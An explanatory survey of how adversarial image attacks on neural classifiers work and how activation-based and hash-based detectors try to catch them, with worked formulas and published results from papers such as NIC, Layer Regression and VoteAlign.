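# Detecting adversarial images from neuron responses and perceptual hashes: how the detectors work and where they fail

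## The problem these detectors try to solve

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered so that a neural network mislabels it, though the change is too small for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such inputs adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They constructed one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of pictures, a network labelled every altered version "ostrich".

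Two kinds of detector try to catch adversarial images. One inspects how the network's neurons respond to an image. The other compares the perceptual hashes of images sent to a service. A perceptual hash is a short code that changes little when the image changes little in appearance. Both kinds of detector face the same attacks, so it helps to start with what those attacks exploit.

### What a classifier computes

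A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The network passes them through a series of layers. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, write the output of layer *i* as

F^i(x) = ReLU(A^i · F^(i−1)(x) + b^i)

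Here A^i is a matrix of learned weights, b^i is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given image. The last layer produces one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. The decision boundary between any two classes is the set of images on which their scores tie. An attacker wants to push an image across a boundary while changing it as little as possible.

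### How large a change the attacker may make

With no limit on the change, an attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog. Researchers therefore set a perturbation bound, the largest change allowed, and state which distance between images they use to measure it. Carlini and Wagner list three common distances: the number of pixels changed (L0), the Euclidean distance (L2), and the largest change to any single value (L∞, "L-infinity").

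The most common bound is 8/255 in L∞. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the bound is written as a fraction because networks usually rescale that range to run from 0 to 1. Under this bound, an attacker may change all 3,072 values, each by up to 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. A value of 3 can fall only to 0, because attacks clip the altered image to the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.

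The 8/255 figure is a convention, and its use in testing detectors is contested. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard attack at 8/255 is so unrealistically strong that even simple detectors catch nearly all of its images, while other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. A high detection rate at that setting may therefore be poor evidence that a detector can catch subtler attacks.

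*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the weakness to small changes adding up across many inputs, which would explain why 3% can be enough. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With weights of size 0.1, 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the sum grows by about 9.6. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move the sum by less than 0.2.

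Szegedy and colleagues saw the same contrast in practice. When they added enough random noise to images of handwritten digits to make them hardly readable, a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Alterations about one-sixteenth as large, computed for that network, reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of the change matters more than its size, and attacks differ mainly in how they find that direction.

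### How an attacker finds a change that works

An attacker who holds a copy of the network can calculate the direction. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to increase it. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

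x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. Every value moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever increases the loss.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the standard case for a stronger version, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes several smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and projects any value outside the bound back to the nearest value within it. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the bound was 8 on the 0–255 scale and each step had size 2. A value that starts at 100 and rises at every step reaches 108 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108.

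A query-based attack needs no copy of the network. The attacker sends images to the service and uses the answers, which may include the probabilities or only the final label. The attack in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) needs only the label. It first blends the original picture with random noise, adding more until the label changes. The result is misclassified but far from the original. The attack then runs a binary search between the original and this noisy picture. It queries a picture partway between them, checks which side of the decision boundary that picture falls on, and narrows the interval until it has a picture just on the wrong side.

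To find which direction to move the boundary picture, the attack sends the service about a hundred copies of it, each with a tiny random change, and notes which copies are still misclassified. It adds up the changes that kept the wrong label and subtracts those that lost it to estimate the gradient's direction. The attack then moves the picture in that direction, halving the step if the wrong label is lost, and searches back towards the original. It repeats this cycle with more copies each time.

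Chen and colleagues used 1,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, and about 70% of their adversarial examples lay within 8/255 of the original. Boundary Attack, an earlier label-only method, needed 20,000 queries to do as well. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

A third route is the transfer attack, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines as computing the adversarial example on a surrogate model whose internals are available, without querying the target. This can work because networks trained separately often make the same mistakes, but its success depends heavily on the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, and it scored 87.3% on clean images. Seven steps of PGD against the network itself cut its accuracy to 50.0%. Examples from an independently trained copy cut it to 64.2%, and examples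 from a copy trained only on ordinary images cut it only to 86.0%.

### What a detector adds

The natural remedy is a network that classifies attacked images correctly, and the most studied way to get one is adversarial training, which puts adversarial examples with their correct labels into the training data. This has made networks more robust, but less accurate on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 such models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack, so it still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images. On clean images it reaches 93.6%, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so it makes more than ten times as many errors.

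A detector decides only whether an input looks adversarial. If it does, the system can refuse to answer, pass the image to a person or block the account, all without recovering the right label. Carlini and Wagner write that researchers turned to detection because attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had repeatedly failed. NIST cites research showing that detection is as difficult as building a robust defence, although it sounds easier.

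Two rates describe a detector's performance. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags by mistake. Most detectors compute a score and flag inputs that score above some threshold. Lowering the threshold increases both rates, so either rate alone is close to meaningless. When Carlini and Wagner tested two early detectors on CIFAR-10, an image dataset for which the detectors' inventors had made no claims, catching 70% of attacks meant also flagging 40% of clean images.

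Recent figures look far better. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) presents a detector for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. The detector flagged 27 of 100,000 normal images, a false positive rate of 0.027%. It also flagged 99.97% of 3,066 successful attacks, meaning those that turned a correct label into a wrong one. These attacks used 40 steps of PGD at a bound of 3/255.

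Even a false positive rate this small can matter, because clean images usually far outnumber adversarial ones. If a service received a million images a day and 100 of them were adversarial, then at VoteAlign's rates it would raise about 270 false alarms and 100 true ones. Nearly three in four alarms would be false.

### What the attacker knows

A detection rate also depends on the attacker's knowledge of the model and access to it. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read outputs. The rate depends too on whether the attacker knows about the detector and has planned for it.

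| What the attacker has | Name of the attack | How the attacker proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's internals | Defence-oblivious attack | Follows the classifier's gradient and ignores any detector |
| The internals of classifier and detector | White-box adaptive attack | Searches for one change that fools both |
| Answers to queries only | Query-based attack | Sends many related images and learns from the answers |
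| A surrogate model | Transfer attack | Computes the image on the surrogate, then sends it to the target |

The rows can overlap. An adaptive attack is any attack designed against a particular defence, so a query-based attacker who spaces out queries to avoid notice is also adaptive. Carlini and Wagner also consider an attacker who knows what kind of detector is in place and how its owner trained it, but not its parameters. That attacker trains a substitute detector, creates images that fool it, and hopes they also fool the real one.

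The defence-oblivious attack is the easiest test, and Carlini and Wagner think any detector should pass it. Wan and Yang tested VoteAlign this way, optimising their attacks against the classifier alone. The detector separated ordinary attacks from normal images very well, but these results don't show how it would perform if the attacker targeted the detector too. Many earlier defences have failed against attackers who targeted them. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes a recurring cycle in which researchers propose defences and stronger attacks later bypass them.

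Sources disagree about how much these attacks threaten real systems. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) argues that white-box attacks are unrealistic against most deployed systems, because their owners guard the parameters closely, and that query rate limits can counter most black-box attacks. NIST acknowledges that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but considers them useful for testing the worst case.

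Rate limiting is a weaker defense than it looks. Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, so a 1,000-query attack would take about 35 seconds. A limit tight enough to stop it would also obstruct many legitimate customers. Chen and colleagues also mention that a service could treat a burst of very similar queries as fraud, which is the idea behind the hash detectors.

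### The missing original

Every definition so far compares an altered image with its original, but a working service has only the image it receives. It therefore can't subtract one from the other to reveal the attack. The pixel values of an altered image need not be unusual, since each lies in the valid range and within a few steps of a value in a genuine photograph.

Researchers who make adversarial images in the laboratory have both the clean image and its adversarial version. This lets them measure, for example, neuron sensitivity, which is the average change in a neuron's output between clean images and their adversarial versions. At run time, a detector can't compute this change for an unknown image because it doesn't have the original. It needs a substitute for the original, and the two families of detector use different substitutes.

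An activation detector compares the network's internal activations on an input with a learned model of normal activations. Its builders fit this model beforehand by running many known images through the network, sometimes with adversarial examples for contrast. For VoteAlign, Wan and Yang trained the scoring parts on 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images and set the alarm threshold with 50,000 normal ones. In use, the detector scores a single image, so it can check even the first one an attacker sends. But the learned model describes images in general rather than the particular original, so the detector may flag an unusual but unaltered photograph, and an attacker who knows the model can try to make an image whose activations fit it.

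A hash detector stores short codes computed from earlier images and uses them to check whether a new image closely resembles one of those. This suits query-based attacks, which send many similar images. In HopSkipJumpAttack, the size of each random change is the current distance from the original divided by the number of pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the attack therefore sends about a hundred images that differ from one another by less than a thousandth of that distance. The detector can notice this resemblance even if no single image looks suspicious. But the method depends on related images being checked against the same store. If a transfer attack sends only one finished image, the detector has no match for it unless the original is already stored.

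## Measuring how strongly neurons react to a perturbation

A barely visible change to an image can greatly change how neurons inside a network respond. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, introduced a way to measure this effect for each neuron, so that they could find and strengthen a network's weak points. Their measure also shows what an activation detector could look for.

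### The formula

Image classifiers are usually convolutional networks, which apply many small filters at every position of the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, one per position, known as a channel. Zhang and colleagues treat a whole channel as one neuron and define its sensitivity as

σ(F_l^m, D̄) = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ ‖F_l^m(xᵢ) − F_l^m(xᵢ′)‖₁ / dim(F_l^m(xᵢ)) ]

F_l^m is the m-th neuron in layer l, and dim is how many numbers it outputs. D̄ is a set of N pairs, each consisting of a clean image xᵢ and its adversarial version xᵢ′. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values. The formula takes the absolute difference between the neuron's outputs on the two images in each pair, averages it over the positions in the channel, and then averages over the pairs.

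For a single pair of images, a channel with four positions might output (1.0, 0.2, 0.0, 0.8) on the clean image and (1.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) on the altered one. The absolute differences are 0.4, 0, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to 1.2, so the sensitivity is 1.2/4 = 0.30. A more stable channel might go from (0.5, 0.9, 0.1, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.8, 0.1, 0.6), which gives 0.2/4 = 0.05. If the signs were kept, the rises and falls in the first channel would largely cancel and its score would also be 0.05.

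The sensitive neurons of a layer are the k neurons with the highest σ. This definition is relative, so every layer has sensitive neurons, even in a network that resists attack well. Zhang and colleagues used the top 10% of each layer in their training experiments.

Layers differ in the typical size of their outputs, so σ is poorly suited to comparing them. To compare layers, the paper uses a sensitivity ratio, which divides the total change by the total size of the clean output instead of by the number of values. This ratio is 1.2/2.0 = 0.60 for the first channel above and 0.2/2.0 = 0.10 for the second.

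These ratios show how a perturbation grows as it passes through a network. Zhang and colleagues attacked VGG-16, a standard network with 13 convolutional layers, using PGD with a bound of 1 on the 0–255 scale. The ratio was 0.47 in the tenth convolutional layer and 1.08 in the thirteenth, where the change was slightly larger than the clean output. In an adversarially trained copy, the ratios at those layers were 0.06 and 0.11. Random noise also changed the activations, in a different pattern that peaked at the third layer, so a large change does not prove that an image was attacked.

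### What the sensitive neurons contribute

A neuron might react strongly without affecting the label. To check this, Zhang and colleagues calculated each neuron's contribution to a label as its output times its weight for that label, because a network's last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the outputs below it. They ran PGD attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label and ranked the neurons feeding the last layer by sensitivity and by contribution to that label. They then compared the two rankings using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

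On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, the coefficient ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across the ten target labels, with a mean of 0.428. The second test used the ResNet-18 network on 200 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and the coefficient exceeded 0.35 for more than 85% of the labels and 0.40 for more than half. The link is moderate, and part of it may come from scale, since a neuron with large outputs tends to score high on both measures. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) provides consistent evidence that successful attacks raised the activations that matter most for the wrong label and lowered those that matter for the right one.

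Attacks aimed at different labels disturbed much the same neurons in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, but different neurons in the late layers. A detector that monitored only a few late neurons could therefore miss attacks aimed at some labels.

The network relies on its sensitive neurons, so they cannot simply be switched off. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of neurons by a factor below 1, and in a comparison network did the same to an equal number of other neurons. At a factor of 0.95, the two networks were about equally accurate on clean images, but the first resisted attack better. At about 0.7, the first network's accuracy on clean images collapsed, while the comparison network could still classify them.

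### Stabilising the sensitive neurons

Zhang and colleagues instead trained the network to keep these neurons' outputs stable. Their method, sensitive neuron stabilising, adds a penalty to the adversarial training loss. The penalty is the summed change in the sensitive neurons' outputs between each clean image and its adversarial version, multiplied by a weight (5 on CIFAR-10). They applied the method to the last six convolutional layers of VGG-16 and tested the result with ten-step PGD at 8/255.

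| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 37.4% |
| Adversarial training, random 10% of neurons stabilised | 83.5% | 35.5% |
| Adversarial training, all neurons stabilised | 85.2% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial training, sensitive 10% stabilised | 86.0% | 39.6% |

Stabilising a random tenth of the neurons was worse than stabilising none, so the choice of neurons mattered. On the ImageNet subset, the method raised accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 13.0%. Both gains are small, and most of the robustness came from adversarial training.

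Later tests suggest caution about gains of this size. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) re-tested CAS and CIFS, two 2021 methods that suppress vulnerable channels. Under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, these methods raised accuracy from 49.12% to 50.02% and 51.30%. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks, they lowered it from 44.28% to 43.40% and 43.65%. Zhang and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, though their gains held under two black-box attacks. Their 39.6% is far below the 75% that Bunzel reports for the most robust CIFAR-10 model at the same bound.

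Zhang and colleagues discuss two earlier methods that use a network's internals to detect adversarial inputs, but write that their own purpose is to find a model's flaws and make it more robust. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021), from the same research group, likewise treats neuron sensitivity as one of 23 measures for judging a model.

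### Another meaning of sensitivity

*One Neuron to Fool Them All* (Suri and Evans, 2020) defines sensitivity differently, as the smallest change to the output of neuron i that makes the network mislabel image x. This value, Δ(i, x), uses the opposite scale, so a low Δ means the neuron is sensitive. Computing Δ requires no attack or altered image, because the method changes the neuron's output directly.

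For the neurons that feed the last layer, there is a simple formula:

Δ(i, x) = (l[y] − l[ŷ]) / (W[i, ŷ] − W[i, y])

Here l[y] is the score of the correct class, l[ŷ] is the score of a rival class, and W[i, ·] gives the neuron's weight for each. Suppose the correct class, "cat", scores 5.0 and "dog" scores 3.0, and a neuron has weight 0.1 for cat and 0.5 for dog. Then Δ = 2.0/0.4 = 5. Raising the neuron's output by 5 adds 0.5 to the cat score and 2.5 to the dog score, so both reach 5.5. A neuron with weight 0.1 for cat and 0.2 for dog would have to rise by 20 to make the scores equal.

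Suri and Evans turned this into an attack. For each image, they picked the neuron with the lowest Δ and computed what the network would output if that neuron alone shifted by Δ. They then searched within the perturbation bound for an altered image that produced this output. Although the search targets a single neuron, other neurons shift too because the attack changes pixels.

In the paper's detailed results, single-neuron attacks were nearly as effective as attacks on the full model on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, although the abstract says they were on both. On an ordinary ImageNet network with an L∞ bound of 4/255, the single-neuron attack succeeded on 98.1% of images, compared with 99.9% for PGD. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a bound of 8/255, it succeeded on 34.1%, compared with 99.9% for PGD. Trying the 16 most sensitive neurons one after another, and counting the attack as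 successful if any attempt worked, closed the gap.

Removing the vulnerable neurons failed here too. When Suri and Evans pruned the most sensitive 20%, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. A training penalty that limits the influence of any single neuron worked better. It cut the success rate of PGD on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 49.5% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 92.9%. But the 16-neuron attack succeeded against this model 66.9% of the time, so testing with PGD alone had considerably overestimated its robustness.

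### Substitutes for the clean image

Zhang and colleagues' measure can't be used as a detector as it stands. It is an average over many images, so it describes a neuron and can't show whether a particular image is adversarial. Computing it also requires the clean version of every adversarial image, which a deployed service does not have.

In *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023) solve the first problem by adding up the changes across neurons to give each image a single score. They avoid the second by comparing the image with a copy that they rotate, blur or rescale themselves. They used the score to choose which unlabelled images were worth labelling by hand. In one test on handwritten digits, they selected the top-scoring 5%, and the network had misclassified 81.8% of those. They excluded adversarial images, so this result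 concerns ordinary mistakes.

A transformed copy of the input is one of four common substitutes for the missing original. *NCCR* (Pu, Song and Wang, 2025) uses such a copy to detect adversarial images. It adds small random noise to the incoming image, runs both versions through the network and records how much each selected neuron changes. The method relies on adversarial images tending to lie close to a decision boundary, where a small disturbance has more effect. Such noise has little effect on most clean images, and it lowered an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 95.01% to 93.49%.

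Pu and colleagues first tried to reduce the neuron changes to a single distance, but the distances for clean and adversarial images overlapped. They therefore trained a small classifier on the full list of changes. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one; guessing gives 0.5. In one CIFAR-10 test, a version trained on three kinds of attack scored 0.989 against PGD and 0.910 against JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels heavily. Pu and colleagues attribute the lower JSMA score to their noise, which spreads over the whole image and so resembles JSMA's changes less. These tests used only standard attacks with default settings, and none was adaptive.

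Some detectors use a transformed copy of the image but check only the network's output. The detector in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) slides a mask across the image and flags the image if the predictions vary too much.

A second substitute is an altered copy of the network. The detector gives both networks the same image and compares their responses. Pu and colleagues compared their method with an earlier detector of this kind, which makes random changes to the network and counts how often the label flips. In the same CIFAR-10 test, the earlier detector scored 0.874 against PGD, well below their method, but 0.968 against JSMA, well above it. The AmI detector, designed for face recognition, alters the network more selectively by strengthening some neurons and weakening others.

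The third is a classifier trained on activations from both clean and adversarial images. *And/or trade-off in artificial neurons* (2021) describes an early version from 2017, in which a second model predicts from the network's internal representations whether the input is adversarial. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) warns that a simple classifier of this sort is not enough protection, because an attacker can include its output in the attack's objective.

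The fourth is a set of statistics describing clean activations, which requires no adversarial examples. *GraphRectify* (2026) lists methods that model how activations are distributed within each class and measure how far a new image's activations lie from that distribution. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) describes NIC, a detector that also models how each layer's activations relate to those of the next. NIC can therefore flag an image when the activations of two layers look normal separately but their combination is unusual.

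## Detectors that learn what normal activations look like

To build an activation detector, one chooses which layers of the network to record, reduces their activations to features, fits a model to those features and sets a threshold for the alarm. Published tests show that the detector's performance depends heavily on each choice.

### From layers to an alarm

Some layers are more useful to a detector than others because a perturbation tends to grow as it passes through the network. In the first layers, it may be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between images. In the last layers it is large, but by then an attacked photograph of a cat may produce much the same activations as a genuine photograph of a dog. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024) compared several choices of layer for a detector that predicts a network's final features from earlier activations.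 They tested it on DeiT, an image classifier with 25 attention layers, using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Against PGD, the AUROC was 0.697 with the first attention layer, 0.567 with the last (little better than guessing), and 0.867 with layers 5, 6 and 7 together.

Activations are easy to record. Common software libraries let a builder attach a hook, a small function that copies a layer's output whenever the network runs. This doesn't change the network, so its accuracy stays the same.

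One layer in the networks that Ma, Liu and colleagues examined in *NIC* (2019) has 802,816 neurons, and a model fitted to that many activations predicts poorly when it has a limited set of training images. Detectors therefore average each channel over its positions, keep only part of the layer, or replace the layer with a short list of class probabilities. Each method discards information. For example, averaging preserves a change that affects a whole channel but may hide one confined to a few positions.

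The builder then chooses the training data. A one-class model learns from clean images alone and flags whatever lies too far from them. With this approach, the builder doesn't have to guess which attacks will come, but the model may also flag unusual clean photographs. A clean-versus-adversarial classifier learns from examples of both, so it can focus on the differences that attacks cause. However, it may learn marks specific to the attacks in its training set. It also needs enough examples. When Wan and Yang raised the number of training pairs for VoteAlign from 256 to 8,000, the average number of missed attacks fell from 10.3 to 1.0.

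Setting the threshold requires only clean images. The simplest method sorts their scores and picks a percentile, so a builder who accepts a false positive rate of 1% chooses the score that 99% of clean images stay below. With a small sample, however, chance can put that percentile too low. Wan and Yang use a stricter method, the Neyman–Pearson rule. They sort n clean scores in ascending order and choose as threshold the score with the smallest rank k for which

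Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) · (1 − α)ⁱ · αⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ

Here α is the target false positive rate, δ is the accepted risk that the true rate exceeds it, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Wan and Yang used 50,000 images, with α = 0.1% and δ = 5%. The formula leaves 38 images above the threshold, whereas the plain percentile would leave 50. The higher threshold allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

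Neither method helps if the clean images a detector sees in use differ from those used to set its threshold. Wan and Yang set the threshold of GeoLID, a comparison detector, on ImageNet photographs, aiming to flag 0.5% of clean images. When they ran it on satellite images, it flagged 57% of the clean ones. Resetting the threshold on satellite images cut this to 0.2%, but the share of attacks caught fell from 84% to 29%.

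### NIC: which neurons respond, and how strongly

Ma and colleagues argue that attacks mostly exploit two channels in a network, where "channel" means a route for an attack, not a grid of numbers from one filter. NIC (neural-network invariant checking) fits a separate set of models to each channel.

The provenance channel concerns which neurons pass activity on. A neuron counts as active if its output is not zero. In the paper's illustration, a typical image of class A activates neurons 1, 2 and 3 in one layer, which lead to neurons 6 and 7 in the next. A typical image of class B activates neurons 2, 3 and 4, which lead to neurons 7 and 8. An adversarial image made from class A activates neurons 1, 2 and 3, but these lead to neurons 7 and 8, a combination typical of neither class.

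The value channel concerns how strongly the neurons respond. An adversarial image may activate the same neurons as a normal image of class B, but with such unusual values that the network gives class A the higher score.

For the value channel, NIC fits a one-class model to each layer's activations on clean images. Provenance is harder, because a direct model of two neighbouring layers could have more than a million inputs. NIC therefore gives each layer l a derived model:

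D_l = softmax ∘ f_l ∘ … ∘ f₁

The symbol ∘ means that each function takes the result of the one to its right. The derived model is the original network up to layer l, with its weights frozen, followed by a new softmax layer trained to predict the class from layer l's output. For every pair of neighbouring layers, NIC joins the two lists of class probabilities into one and fits a one-class model to the joined list. With ten classes, this list has 20 numbers, however many neurons the layers contain.

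In an example from Ma and colleagues, an early layer that responds to wings and fur may point to a bat, and the next layer, which responds to the number of wings, may point to a bird. Clean images sometimes produce that sequence, but they hardly ever produce "dog" followed by "bird", so NIC treats such a jump as a sign of attack.

When a new image arrives, NIC computes how well it fits each value model and provenance model, and a final one-class model combines these results into a decision. All the models are one-class support vector machines, which draw a boundary around the clean training data. A function called the kernel determines what shapes the boundary can take. In a comparison on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, models with a kernel that allows closed, curved boundaries caught every adversarial image, while models with a kernel that allows only straight boundaries caught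 fewer than half in 14 of 15 tests.

Ma and colleagues (2019) tested NIC against 11 attacks, using 100 adversarial images per attack and network. On MNIST, NIC caught every image from the gradient-based attacks, with false positive rates of 2.5% to 3.8%. On CIFAR-10, it caught 91% to 100%, with false positive rates of 3.8% and 4.2%. On ImageNet, it caught more than 90% in most tests, but it also wrongly flagged 7.2% to 14.6% of clean images.

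The detector needed both value and provenance models because each kind missed many adversarial images that the other caught. In the ImageNet comparison, the value models alone caught 99% of images made with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly, while the provenance models alone caught 30%. Against an attack that changes a few pixels heavily, the value models caught 29% and the provenance models 100%. The full detector had a false positive rate of 7.2%, the sum of the rates for the value models (1.4%) and the provenance models (5.8%).

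### Dense-layer analysis: a second network as the alarm

Sperl (2023), in *Defending Neural Networks with Activation Analysis*, instead trains a detector on attacks. The detector, dense-layer analysis, consists of the classifier being protected (the target model) and a second neural network (the alarm model). Each neuron in a dense layer receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Dense layers usually come near the end of a convolutional classifier and produce one number per neuron, so their outputs don't need to be averaged over positions.

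Software testing inspired Sperl's detector. Some testers of neural networks measure neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of test inputs activates, and look for inputs that activate the rest. Sperl assumes that the same activation values also carry information about whether an input is adversarial.

To train the alarm model, the builder first creates adversarial examples against the target model, then records the target model's dense-layer activations on clean and adversarial images. The alarm model learns to tell the two sets of activations apart. In use, it receives the dense-layer activations for each image that the target model classifies.

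For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Sperl used five attacks, including the fast gradient sign method and PGD. One experiment trained an alarm model on a single attack and tested it on a mixture that included attacks it had not been trained on. Another experiment added noisy but harmless images to the clean ones. Random noise also changes activations, as Zhang and colleagues found, so without this control an alarm model could score well just by detecting noise.

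Unlike a fixed distance measure, a second network can find patterns that nobody specified in advance. But an attacker who obtains a copy of the network can target it too. Sperl tested adaptive attacks separately from the main experiments. For a later version, which gives the alarm model gradients instead of activations, the thesis measures how much work the detector adds for an attacker by counting the attack steps needed before at least 80% of attempts succeed.

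### Layer Regression: predicting late layers from earlier ones

Mumcu and Yilmaz start from the growth of the perturbation itself. If x is a clean image, x′ its adversarial version and aᵢ the output of layer i, they argue that for a network of n layers

‖aₙ(x′) − aₙ(x)‖∞ > ‖a₁(x′) − a₁(x)‖∞

so the largest change in the last layer exceeds the largest change in the first. Their reasoning is that an attacker maximises the loss, and the loss rises with the distance between the network's outputs for the two images. The attack therefore pushes the last layer as far as possible, while the perturbation bound keeps the change at the input small. In between, a change aligned with the network's weights grows from layer to layer.

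Suppose a function predicts the last layer's activations from the first layer's, and small changes in its input cause only small changes in its prediction. An adversarial image changes the first layer only slightly, so the prediction stays close to the one for the original image. The actual last layer changes much more, so the prediction error rises. In a simplified case with one number per layer, a clean image might have a first-layer activation of 1.0, a predicted last-layer activation of 2.0 and an actual one of 2.1, which gives an error of 0.1. The adversarial version might have a first-layer activation of 1.05, a predicted last-layer activation of 2.1 and an actual one of 4.0, which gives an error of 1.9. The detector uses only this error, so it can work without the original image.

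Mumcu and Yilmaz present the inequality as a theorem, but its proof assumes the growth from layer to layer rather than deriving it. The proof also assumes that the attacker maximises the loss, so it does not cover an attacker who stops as soon as the label changes or who deliberately limits the change in the last layers.

The working detector differs from the theory in several ways. It predicts the next-to-last layer, because the last one holds probabilities, and it uses slices of several layers as input, because the first layer alone predicts the final features poorly. For the ResNet-50 network, the inputs came from the 5th, 8th and 13th of 15 layers of one type, which are intermediate rather than early layers. A small network with two hidden layers learns to make the prediction from clean images by minimising the mean squared error. The detection threshold is a chosen percentile of the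 errors on clean images, such as the 99th.

In their 2024 experiments, Mumcu and Yilmaz tested Layer Regression on seven attacks and six networks. Its average AUROC was 0.982 on ImageNet and 0.970 on CIFAR-100, while the best of seven other methods scored 0.893 and 0.765. The comparison somewhat favors Layer Regression because five of the other methods were designed to clean images, and Mumcu and Yilmaz turned them into detectors by checking whether cleaning changed the label. AUROC also averages over all false positive rates, so the 0.982 does not show how many attacks the detector would catch at a false positive rate of 1%.

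Layer Regression is fast, taking 0.4 milliseconds per image. It did slightly worse against the smallest perturbations tested, about 2.6/255, as expected for a method that depends on how far the activations move. Mumcu and Yilmaz left attacks that target the classifier and detector at once to future work.

### Designs from 2026

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of provenance from neighbouring layers to the whole network. For each image, it builds a graph whose nodes are the channels and neurons with activations above a threshold. Each node has summary statistics, such as its mean activation and the fraction of its output that is zero. An edge connects two nodes if one feeds into the other, with the learned weight between them attached. A graph neural network, which updates each node with information from its neighbours, then classifies the whole graph as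 clean or adversarial.

NeuroTrace performed well on CIFAR-10, but the test was easy because the perturbations could reach 0.3 of the full colour range, almost ten times the usual 8/255. Each test set had 200 clean images, so a 1% false positive rate means two false alarms. Building a graph took 16 to 21 seconds per image, and Ben Hmida and colleagues consider the method best suited to offline work such as audits and investigations.

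*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, then approximately reconstructs the activations from them. SAEgis uses one with 32,768 features, of which 64 are active at a time.

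SAEgis needs to know which features respond to attacks. The model divides an image into pieces called tokens, and SAEgis scores feature i on image x as

scoreᵢ(x) = maxₜ aᵢ,ₜ(x) · log(1 + nᵢ(x))

where aᵢ,ₜ is the feature's activation at token t and nᵢ is the number of tokens at which it is active. The score is high for features that respond strongly, widely or both. SAEgis selects the 256 features whose average score rises most from clean to adversarial images. For a new image, it counts how many of these are active at each token, takes the average, and raises an alarm if this exceeds the 98th percentile for clean images.

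This design falls between the one-class and attack-trained approaches because its features became useful only after the researchers used attacks to select them. In a side experiment, the autoencoder's reconstruction error was almost the same for clean and adversarial images, so the obvious one-class test, flagging images with high error, would barely separate them.

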